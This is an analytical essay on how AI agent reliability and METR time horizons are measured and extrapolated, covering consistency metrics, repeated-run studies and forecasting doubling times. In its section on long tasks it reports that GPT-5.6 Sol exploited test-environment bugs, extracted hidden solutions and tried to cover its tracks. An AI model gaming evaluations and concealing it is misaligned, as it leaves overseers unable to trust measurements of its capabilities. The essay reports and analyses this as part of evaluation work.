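
### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University split reliability into four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics.

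| Dimension | Question | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Run each task five times and compare the outcomes, the steps and the resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change a little? | Reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail, then compare success rates |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Ask for its confidence after each task and compare that with the result |
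| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Have an AI judge look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund, and rate how serious they are |

The score for outcome consistency on one task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that solves a task in 7 of 10 runs scores (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16. It would score 0.64 with 9 successes and 0 with 5. The researchers then average the scores over all tasks.

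An agent that fails all ten runs scores 1 for outcome consistency, the same as one that succeeds on all ten, because the formula measures only whether the agent gets the same result each time. In the results table of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the 14 more accurate agents. Using only five runs also raises the scores a little. An agent with an even chance of completing a task should score 0, but it averages 0.2 over five runs because it sometimes gets the same result four or five times by luck.

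The formula in the first version of the paper contained an error that gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a post about that version, and those figures came from the faulty formula. With the corrected formula, some newer models and other fixes to the test, the tracker's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

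### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months and ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA's validation set, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

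Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that consistent behaviour is easier with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web.

Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Recent models also broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

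The results on predictability matter most for someone deciding what to check. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, and recent models have become much better at this. But an agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help a user find the failures. The agent also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0%, scores 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence gives a user almost no help in finding the one in five results that are wrong.

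### What the overall score hides

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. That is sensible, but some of their other choices make reliability seem to improve faster, while others make it seem to improve more slowly.

Robustness scores have little room to rise, since every agent already scores between 0.84 and 0.99. The test for failing tools may be too easy. According to the published outline of the code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it reports the failure to the agent, so the agent sees a failure on only about 2% of calls. An agent can therefore score well without being good at recovering from failures.

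The predictability component of the overall score may exaggerate the improvement. It is a Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.43 if it succeeded on 30% of them and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%, without getting any better at judging which tasks it would fail. The agents' actual scores range from 0.43 to 0.84, the widest range of the three components, so some of the gain in "reliability" is probably a gain in accuracy.

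The reliability scale also makes large differences look small. The bottom agent scores 0.69 overall and the top agent 0.87, a gap of 0.18, while their accuracy differs by 58 points. The top agent's shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 58% smaller than the bottom agent's (0.13 against 0.31), and its failure rate is 70% lower. Reliability still lags accuracy on this measure, but by much less. These figures compare the best and worst agents, not the newest and oldest, so they don't show how fast reliability or accuracy has changed.

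I would therefore put more weight on the separate scores than on the overall one. Rabanser and colleagues also advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their application. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) drops the combined score and recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing begins.

The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and an AI judge rates the safety violations. The researchers also set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. They warn that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that need more randomness to do their best work.

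It is also a snapshot. In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents and did not yet include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

### Repeated runs with newer models

Other researchers have since run newer models many times on the same tasks. They usually report how many tasks an agent solves every time. Unlike Princeton's consistency score, this measure doesn't go up when an agent fails a task on every run.

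*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. GPT-5.2, which Princeton also tested, succeeded on 46.3% of runs but solved only 11.8% of the tasks all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of runs and solved 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times, about four times as many as GPT-5.2. On this test, consistency improved much faster than average success, the opposite of Princeton's overall pattern.

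The improvement was uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86.8% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 22.0% in all 20. The open model Kimi K3 solved 93.9% at least once and 17.6% every time. Claude Opus 5 solved the most tasks in all 20 runs, at 47.5%, so even the most reliable agent failed at least once on more than half of the tasks.

The leading models were much closer to perfect consistency on *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which has 467 tasks that require long chains of calls to other software. Each of 19 models attempted every task five times. Each solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved on all five runs ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. For the leading models this share was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average score, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Rabanser and colleagues had found that small models are often at least as consistent as large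 ones. The two studies' different measures may explain the disagreement, since a small model that always fails the hard tasks looks consistent under the formula Rabanser and colleagues used.

A model with a higher average success rate can also be less reliable. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for Astra, but Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 would therefore be the better choice for a programmer who can test several attempts, and Astra for one who needs a task solved every time.

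Robustness looks worse under harder conditions than Princeton used. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that had several hazards added to the agent's environment. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. All 13 models that ran four times lost more tasks by failing every attempt than by becoming inconsistent, so retrying would often not have helped. Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones.

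### From 50% to 80% success

METR's time horizons also separate average from dependable success, with one horizon for 50% success and a shorter one for 80%. Both have lengthened. The 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) to 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple rule connecting the two horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

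0.5^(t/h)

so success halves with each further horizon of task length. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. This is the arithmetic of compounding errors, applied to minutes instead of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's rule | 80% horizon measured by METR |
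|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The rule worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, but badly for Opus 4.5. Between those two models the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon did not quite double. Noise may explain part of this, because the error bars for Opus 4.5 are wide. A researcher at METR (2026) wrote that he had no idea whether its true 50% horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But even if it were 1 hour 49 minutes, the bottom of METR's range, the rule would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the one METR measured.

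Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is nearly seven times as long as Opus 4.5's. Its 50% horizon is at least 3.3 times as long, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were actually 33 hours, the ratio between its two horizons would be the same as for Opus 4.5, so the table doesn't show whether the gap between them has narrowed. The comparison is also rough because METR has enlarged its set of tasks since it first measured Opus 4.5.

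In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption that the failure rate is constant. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis persuaded him that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. With the rate of decline he considers typical, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be about 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes, though the remaining gap still puzzled him.

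Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for AI, as Ord noted in 2025. For example, half of all tasks might be hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour, and half easy, with a 50% horizon of 20 hours. If the agent follows Ord's original rule exactly within each group, its 50% horizon across all tasks is about 3 hours 14 minutes. The rule would then predict an 80% horizon of about an hour, but the actual one would be 41 minutes because the hard tasks cause failures even when they are short.

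Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if the failure rate stays constant during a task, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task once, even if some tasks are harder than others. If the failure rate falls during a task, two successes at one hour should be as likely as one success on a task longer than two hours. If it rises, the equivalent task should be shorter than two hours. In METR's data, the equivalent task for the median leading model was about 79 minutes long on METR's original tasks and about 86 minutes on the larger set.

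Zhao's results count against Ord's second view, that the risk falls, but only under several assumptions that METR's data cannot test. On the larger set of tasks, the evidence disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. Zhao also cannot tell whether the risk rises during a task or whether long tasks are harder for AI than their length in human time suggests.

An 80% horizon therefore doesn't measure reliability in Princeton's sense, because an agent could reach it by solving four fifths of the tasks every time and the rest never. METR's data lie between that extreme and independent runs. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which Zhao also discusses, Moss (2026)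 argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten once you account for differences in difficulty between tasks.

### Tasks that need 99% success

Under Ord's original rule, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or about four minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's fitted curve has two parameters, so Opus 4.5's two horizons are enough to extend it to 99%, which gives about seven seconds. Extending METR's curve for Mythos Preview in the same way gives four minutes at most. Ord reports that the curve he prefers gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long as METR's curve does. None of these figures is a measurement, and the spread between them is a good reason not to quote any.

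METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could decide the result. If one task in a hundred has a broken test that rejects correct solutions, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to lengthen at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, but their current lengths would still be unknown.

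Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before their unpredictability stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach those rates. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since agents would be fully reliable within three years if the trend in their first results continued in a straight line. But they expect each further step to be as hard as the last, so that going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

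Such standards are also hard for people to meet. According to Ord's reading of METR's results, its human testers succeeded on only about half of the tasks at the 90-minute mark. A low 99% horizon is a reason to keep checks in place, but it doesn't show that a person working alone would do better.

A firm that needs 99% success on a particular job has to test that job directly. It would need 299 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 99%, or 473 runs if one of them fails. The requests should vary as much as customers' requests do, since repeating one prompt 299 times tests only consistency. The firm would have to repeat the test when the developer replaces the model.

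## Project the trend and judge how far to trust it

A firm can test the agents on sale today, but planning for 2028 requires extrapolating from past models' results to models that nobody has built. Most people who do this use METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Others use scores on a single benchmark, such as the Remote Labor Index.

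### How METR gets a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR still follows the same steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, usually about four attempts per task. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores every attempt.
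3. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, in which the chance of success p falls as the task length t rises: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t). At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β).
4. METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by a factor of two.

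Suppose the fit for an agent gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. The 50% horizon is then 2^7, or 128 minutes. The same curve gives a 65% chance on a 64-minute task and 35% on a 256-minute task.

For example, in METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has a horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 5.9 times in 877 days, or once every 148 days.

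METR's method does not force the trend to be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR uses release dates only to plot the horizons, so the steady growth is a finding about the models.

METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer would finish in two hours. A programmer who already knew the code might need much less time.

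### Seven months, four months or 89 days

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR (2026) later remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time depended on where the trend line started. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, but the original figure was seven months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a figure of 3.6 months from The Information, a technology news site.

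A tenfold rise takes about 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10). The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from a work week (40 hours) to a work year (2,000 hours), which is 5.64 doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Tenfold rise | Work week to work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 21 months | 36 months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, January 2026 table | 14 months | 24 months |
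| About 4 months | Later readings | 13 months | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | Press reports of METR's November 2026 update | 12 months | 20 months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January 2026 table | 10 months | 16 months |

The slowest and fastest figures put the same event 20 months apart.

Part of the difference comes from a change in the tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older set and 89 on the new one, for which METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR considers the new set better, but says it probably measures a slightly different trend. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on fewer than a dozen record-setting models. A few weeks after publishing the figure, it corrected a mistake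 in its fitting.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, also extends METR's trend lines to a work week, a work month and a work year. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. That range accounts only for the choice of models and leaves out the uncertainty in METR's tasks, so the true range is wider.

### Four curves through two scores

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 12.4 months. That is a 16.5-fold increase, or 4.05 doublings, one every 3.1 months. The Center for AI Safety also says the score doubles every three months, as Welingelichte Kringen reports. That pace cannot last, because the score would pass its maximum of 100% in March 2027, about four months after the November ranking.

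A logistic curve avoids this because it flattens as it nears 100%. If the score s follows such a curve, ln(s / (1 − s)) rises at a constant rate. It went from −3.66 to −0.35, or 0.267 a month. A score of 80% corresponds to 1.39, which is 1.74 above the November value and would take about six and a half months to reach at that rate.

Other curves pass through the same two points. Some projects may be impossible for any agent that can't see and act in the client's world, and the logistic curve could then level off at, say, 70%. Or the score could rise by the same 3.1 points every month.

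| Curve | Early February 2027 | Late May 2027 | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 80% | Over 100% | Early February 2027 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 100% | 60% | 80% | Late May 2027 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 70% | 54% | 63% | Never |
| Straight line | 50% | 62% | November 2027 |

All four match the two scores exactly, so those scores can't be used to choose between them. A top score of around 55% in an early February ranking would rule out the exponential. But with 240 projects, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is too wide to tell the other three apart.

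The endpoints are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the first score runs from about 1% to 5%. The logistic curve reaches 80% about five months after the November ranking if it starts at 1%, and more than eight months after if it starts at 5%. A better harness in October 2025 might also have raised the first score, which would make the rise less steep.

The last point depends on one model, Claude Fable 5.2. Without it, the best score in November would have been Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3%, and the same logistic calculation would give 80% in January 2028 instead of May 2027. Fable 5.2 may have started a period of faster progress, or it may be unusually good at this kind of work. Results from the next two or three frontier models will show which.

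### Whether a plateau is coming

METR's horizons have no maximum, so an exponential never becomes impossible in the way it does for a percentage. It could still slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concludes that the data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. Its formula is

h = γ × 1 / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

where h is the 50% horizon, d the release date, γ the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how fast and when the curve rises. The paper suggests a reason for a plateau, too. Gains from larger models and more data levelled off, and reasoning models then added a burst of improvement that will also run out.

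METR answers that a logistic curve fits badly because growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing. The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Well before the curve bends, the formula is almost the same as

h ≈ γ × e^δ₂ × e^(δ₁d)

which is a plain exponential. Doubling the ceiling γ and lowering δ₂ by 0.69 leaves h unchanged, so the early data cannot reveal how high the ceiling is. METR says that small changes in such data move the fitted ceiling wildly, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* concedes that data alone cannot rule out either view.

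That study appeared in February 2026, and later readings have been higher. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and Faisal, again citing The Information, gives about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. A plateau at a few hours is therefore no longer plausible, but one at several hundred hours still fits all the readings. So nobody can check a forecast of a plateau unless it gives a number of hours and a date.

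Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". Both claims need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same change in temperature, and he thinks AI capability has no such scale. The two best-known measures support his view, because frontier models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen roughly linearly while their time horizons have grown exponentially. A forecaster can sensibly project either measure, but exponential growth in time horizons may not mean that the underlying ability is growing exponentially.

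Nguyen and Fithian found a case of this within METR's scale. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so a trend line that starts in 2024 includes some of the easy stretch.

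The easy stretch cannot explain all of the speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025. If Astra's was about 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon doubled every three and a half months over a range where Nguyen and Fithian found no such easy stretch.

### Too few long tasks

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks to measure them, but it has few. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of all 228 tasks because it had no valid human times for them.

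The estimates for recent models are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed how noisy the measurements are.

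Cheating can also make horizon estimates unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Depending on how METR treats the cheating, it estimates the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR considers none of the three estimates a reliable measure of the model. Only five tasks in the set take people 16 hours or longer, so a few disputed runs on long tasks can change the estimate a lot.

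It is also unclear what a horizon of several months would mean. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a team could split them up among its members. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that most projects of many months also divide into pieces. If agents could dependably do 80-hour pieces, some of them might manage the others and keep a project of any size going. She doubts this would work fully, since splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Even so, the step from a work week to a work year could be much shorter, or much less meaningful, than 5.64 doublings suggest.

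METR has tried to fix the measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The figures for Astra's horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time come from press accounts of this update, so they are best taken from METR directly.

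### Whether the trend carries over to other work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer. Ord observed in 2025 that reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent gains, works best on such tasks. It is unclear how far progress on them extends to the rest of a job.

The extension fails for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long the freelancer had needed and compared each model's pass rate across the groups. The rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length, whereas a time horizon requires it to fall. Models could not do some jobs that were quick for freelancers, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, and finished some long ones, such as digital art, in minutes. The slight rise could easily be chance, because even Claude Fable 5 passed only 38 projects, but a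 steep fall would probably have been visible.

Astra reportedly has an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person a week. It completed 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. If its software result applied to remote work in general, we would expect it to complete well over half.

METR found similar limits on judgment. In its November tests, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

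In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares projected time horizons with agents' performance on work inside AI companies. By his estimate, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's data somewhat overstate task lengths, because a specialist who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Naam argues that this can't account for the whole gap, which he finds has widened.

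The pace looks different at other success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success on the company's own research tasks in March and October 2026:

| Human work the task requires | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Curves like METR's, fitted through the midpoints of the two ranges, put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. On the same curves the 80% horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to about 16.

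This is a rough calculation from two ranges, and the 80% figures lie far outside them. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam is right about the level and about dependable success, while METR's trend is a fair guide to how fast the tasks that agents complete half the time are getting longer. Success rates also varied widely around OpenAI's average. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

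Toby Ord has raised another objection, which is cost. A longer horizon is worth less if each run costs more, and a trend that depends on growing budgets can last only as long as someone pays. METR's "expenditure horizon" is meant to measure this. It is the budget at which spending on an agent and spending on a person yield the same improvement. Below it the agent is cheaper, and above it the person is. The Decoder reports that the six models in METR's July test of speeding up model training had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300.

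At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. Researchers run many agents at once, so these figures aren't costs per task. But they show that AI companies get their results with budgets that few other employers would approve.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Several careful forecasts turned out too low. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. She had started from Opus 4.5's five hours and a doubling time of a little over six months, then raised the result in case the recent pace was faster. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By 5 March she called her forecast "much too conservative" and guessed more than 100 hours.

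Her second forecast may be too high. If Astra was at 40 hours in early September, doubling every 3.6 months would bring the record to about 85 hours by the end of December. Her first forecast was too low mainly because she trusted the long-run doubling time over the recent one.

The January table allows a check on the doubling times. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in that table, and Astra came out 283 days after Opus 4.5. The horizon in September should have been about 15 hours at 196 days per doubling, 24 hours at 131 days, and 49 hours at 89 days. Astra's reported horizon of a work week lies between the last two. The slowest rate, roughly the seven-month doubling time that many articles still repeat, was the furthest off. But one comparison is weak evidence, because METR changed its tasks in between and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to 12.

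Kwa and colleagues forecast in 2025 that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if their results carried over to real work. That forecast now looks slow for METR's tasks. A work month of 167 hours is about two doublings from a work week, which takes 13 months even at the slowest rate in the table. Whether the results carry over to real work is much less certain, given what happens inside OpenAI.

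Forecasts from the Remote Labor Index would also have been too low. The scores available in mid-February 2026 were 2.5% and 4.17%. A logistic curve through them predicts 14% for 10 November and an exponential curve predicts 15%, but the actual score was 41.3%. The same types of curve drawn through the first score and July's 15.8%, which I date to mid-July, predict 32% and 37%. By July the rise was clearer and the forecast had to cover only four months. The two February forecasts were close to each other but too low by a factor of nearly three, so agreement between curves doesn't show that a forecast is reliable.

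Experts who follow AI research also guessed low. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated an acceleration of about twofold and credited most of it to AI, though it allowed that the true figure could be 1.3 or 3. The two measures are not identical, but Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low.

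*AI 2027*, published in 2025, overestimated the length of tasks agents could complete. According to Naam, its fast scenario had agents by now completing software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The reported record on METR's tasks is about a week, and on Naam's figures the scenario overstates task length in real work at AI companies more than a hundredfold. The forecasters had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ widely, and they have since revised the forecast.

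On how much AI speeds up its own development, thezvi reads METR's finding about Anthropic as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. That reading has weaker support than the comparison of task lengths because it depends on a heavily redacted report. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup. Further automation could instead make the estimate too low.

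Forecasters have nonetheless revised their predictions quickly since the METR report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, as now saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A skeptic in the same article objects that the METR report "is missing too much". In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does. He says he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

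## Use and cite a failure rate once it has been checked

Even a sound failure rate can mislead someone who uses it for the wrong purpose. A manager deciding what an agent may do needs a figure for the agent the firm runs. A writer citing a study needs wording that will still be true next year, and a researcher publishing a study has to record enough detail for both of them to use it.

### Look up the agent you run

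Headline benchmark results usually come from the best model in a good harness, but many firms run something else. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* analysed usage data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers. GPT-4o was still the most common model in their requests in March 2026, 22 months after its release. About 22% of the organisations were using it, roughly the same share as used the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Customers try new models quickly but retire old ones slowly, and more than 70% use at least three.

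For a firm that runs GPT-4o, the relevant score on TheAgentCompany is that model's 8.6%, not Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30.3%. A 2024 study of GPT-4o is still current for that firm. GPT-4o was also the most common main model in papers from the same months, which means many researchers who lagged behind the frontier were testing what firms used.

Datadog has data only on its own customers, who rely on cloud services more than most companies do. A count of requests may also give a lot of weight to simple, high-volume jobs such as tagging text, for which an old model is good enough. The venture capital firm a16z found a similar pattern in an undated survey of large companies. Of those that used OpenAI, 46% had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro in production, and companies often kept older models because they "work well enough". Anthropic's customers were more up to date, with 75% using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5.

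Some firms do run the best model they can get. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Ten said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all leading models at the time. The teams said the models cost little compared with the doctors or engineers whose time they save. But switching to a newer model can break an agent whose prompts and harness the team has adjusted to an older one, and at least one team kept an old model for that reason.

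The harness matters as much as the model here. In the survey Pan and colleagues ran alongside their interviews, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 27 steps per task on TheAgentCompany, with no one to correct it. The same model may therefore fail less often in a closely supervised job than a benchmark suggests.

People who use AI for free often have a weaker model than the one in the headlines. OpenAI began bringing GPT-6 to ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October 2026. Users of the free and cheapest paid plans get the lighter GPT-6 Luna, while other paying users get GPT-6 Sol, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers*. OpenAI says that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, The Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. Free users had already moved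 to the weakest model of the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna, in exchange for more chats, according to The Decoder. Engadget's August guide to the free version, *ChatGPT*, says they had a single reasoning mode and no slider to adjust it.

A health agency worried about the advice people get from free ChatGPT therefore needs results for Luna, tested with free users' settings and on questions from ordinary people. A score for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, good or bad, would be the wrong evidence.

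### When to test again

A firm can ignore most model releases if it isn't changing its agent. It should test again when one of these things happens:

1. **The model changes.** This includes upgrades within the same family. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026), a framework for choosing and budgeting coding models, treats such an upgrade as a scheduled event that requires new benchmarks and new cost estimates.
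2. **The provider changes what a product name covers.** OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* that the default model and usage limits can change over time. Iacono notes that Anthropic could pass Claude Fable 5 requests that set off its safeguards to Opus 4.8.
3. **Somebody changes the harness.** Even a new prompt or tool counts.
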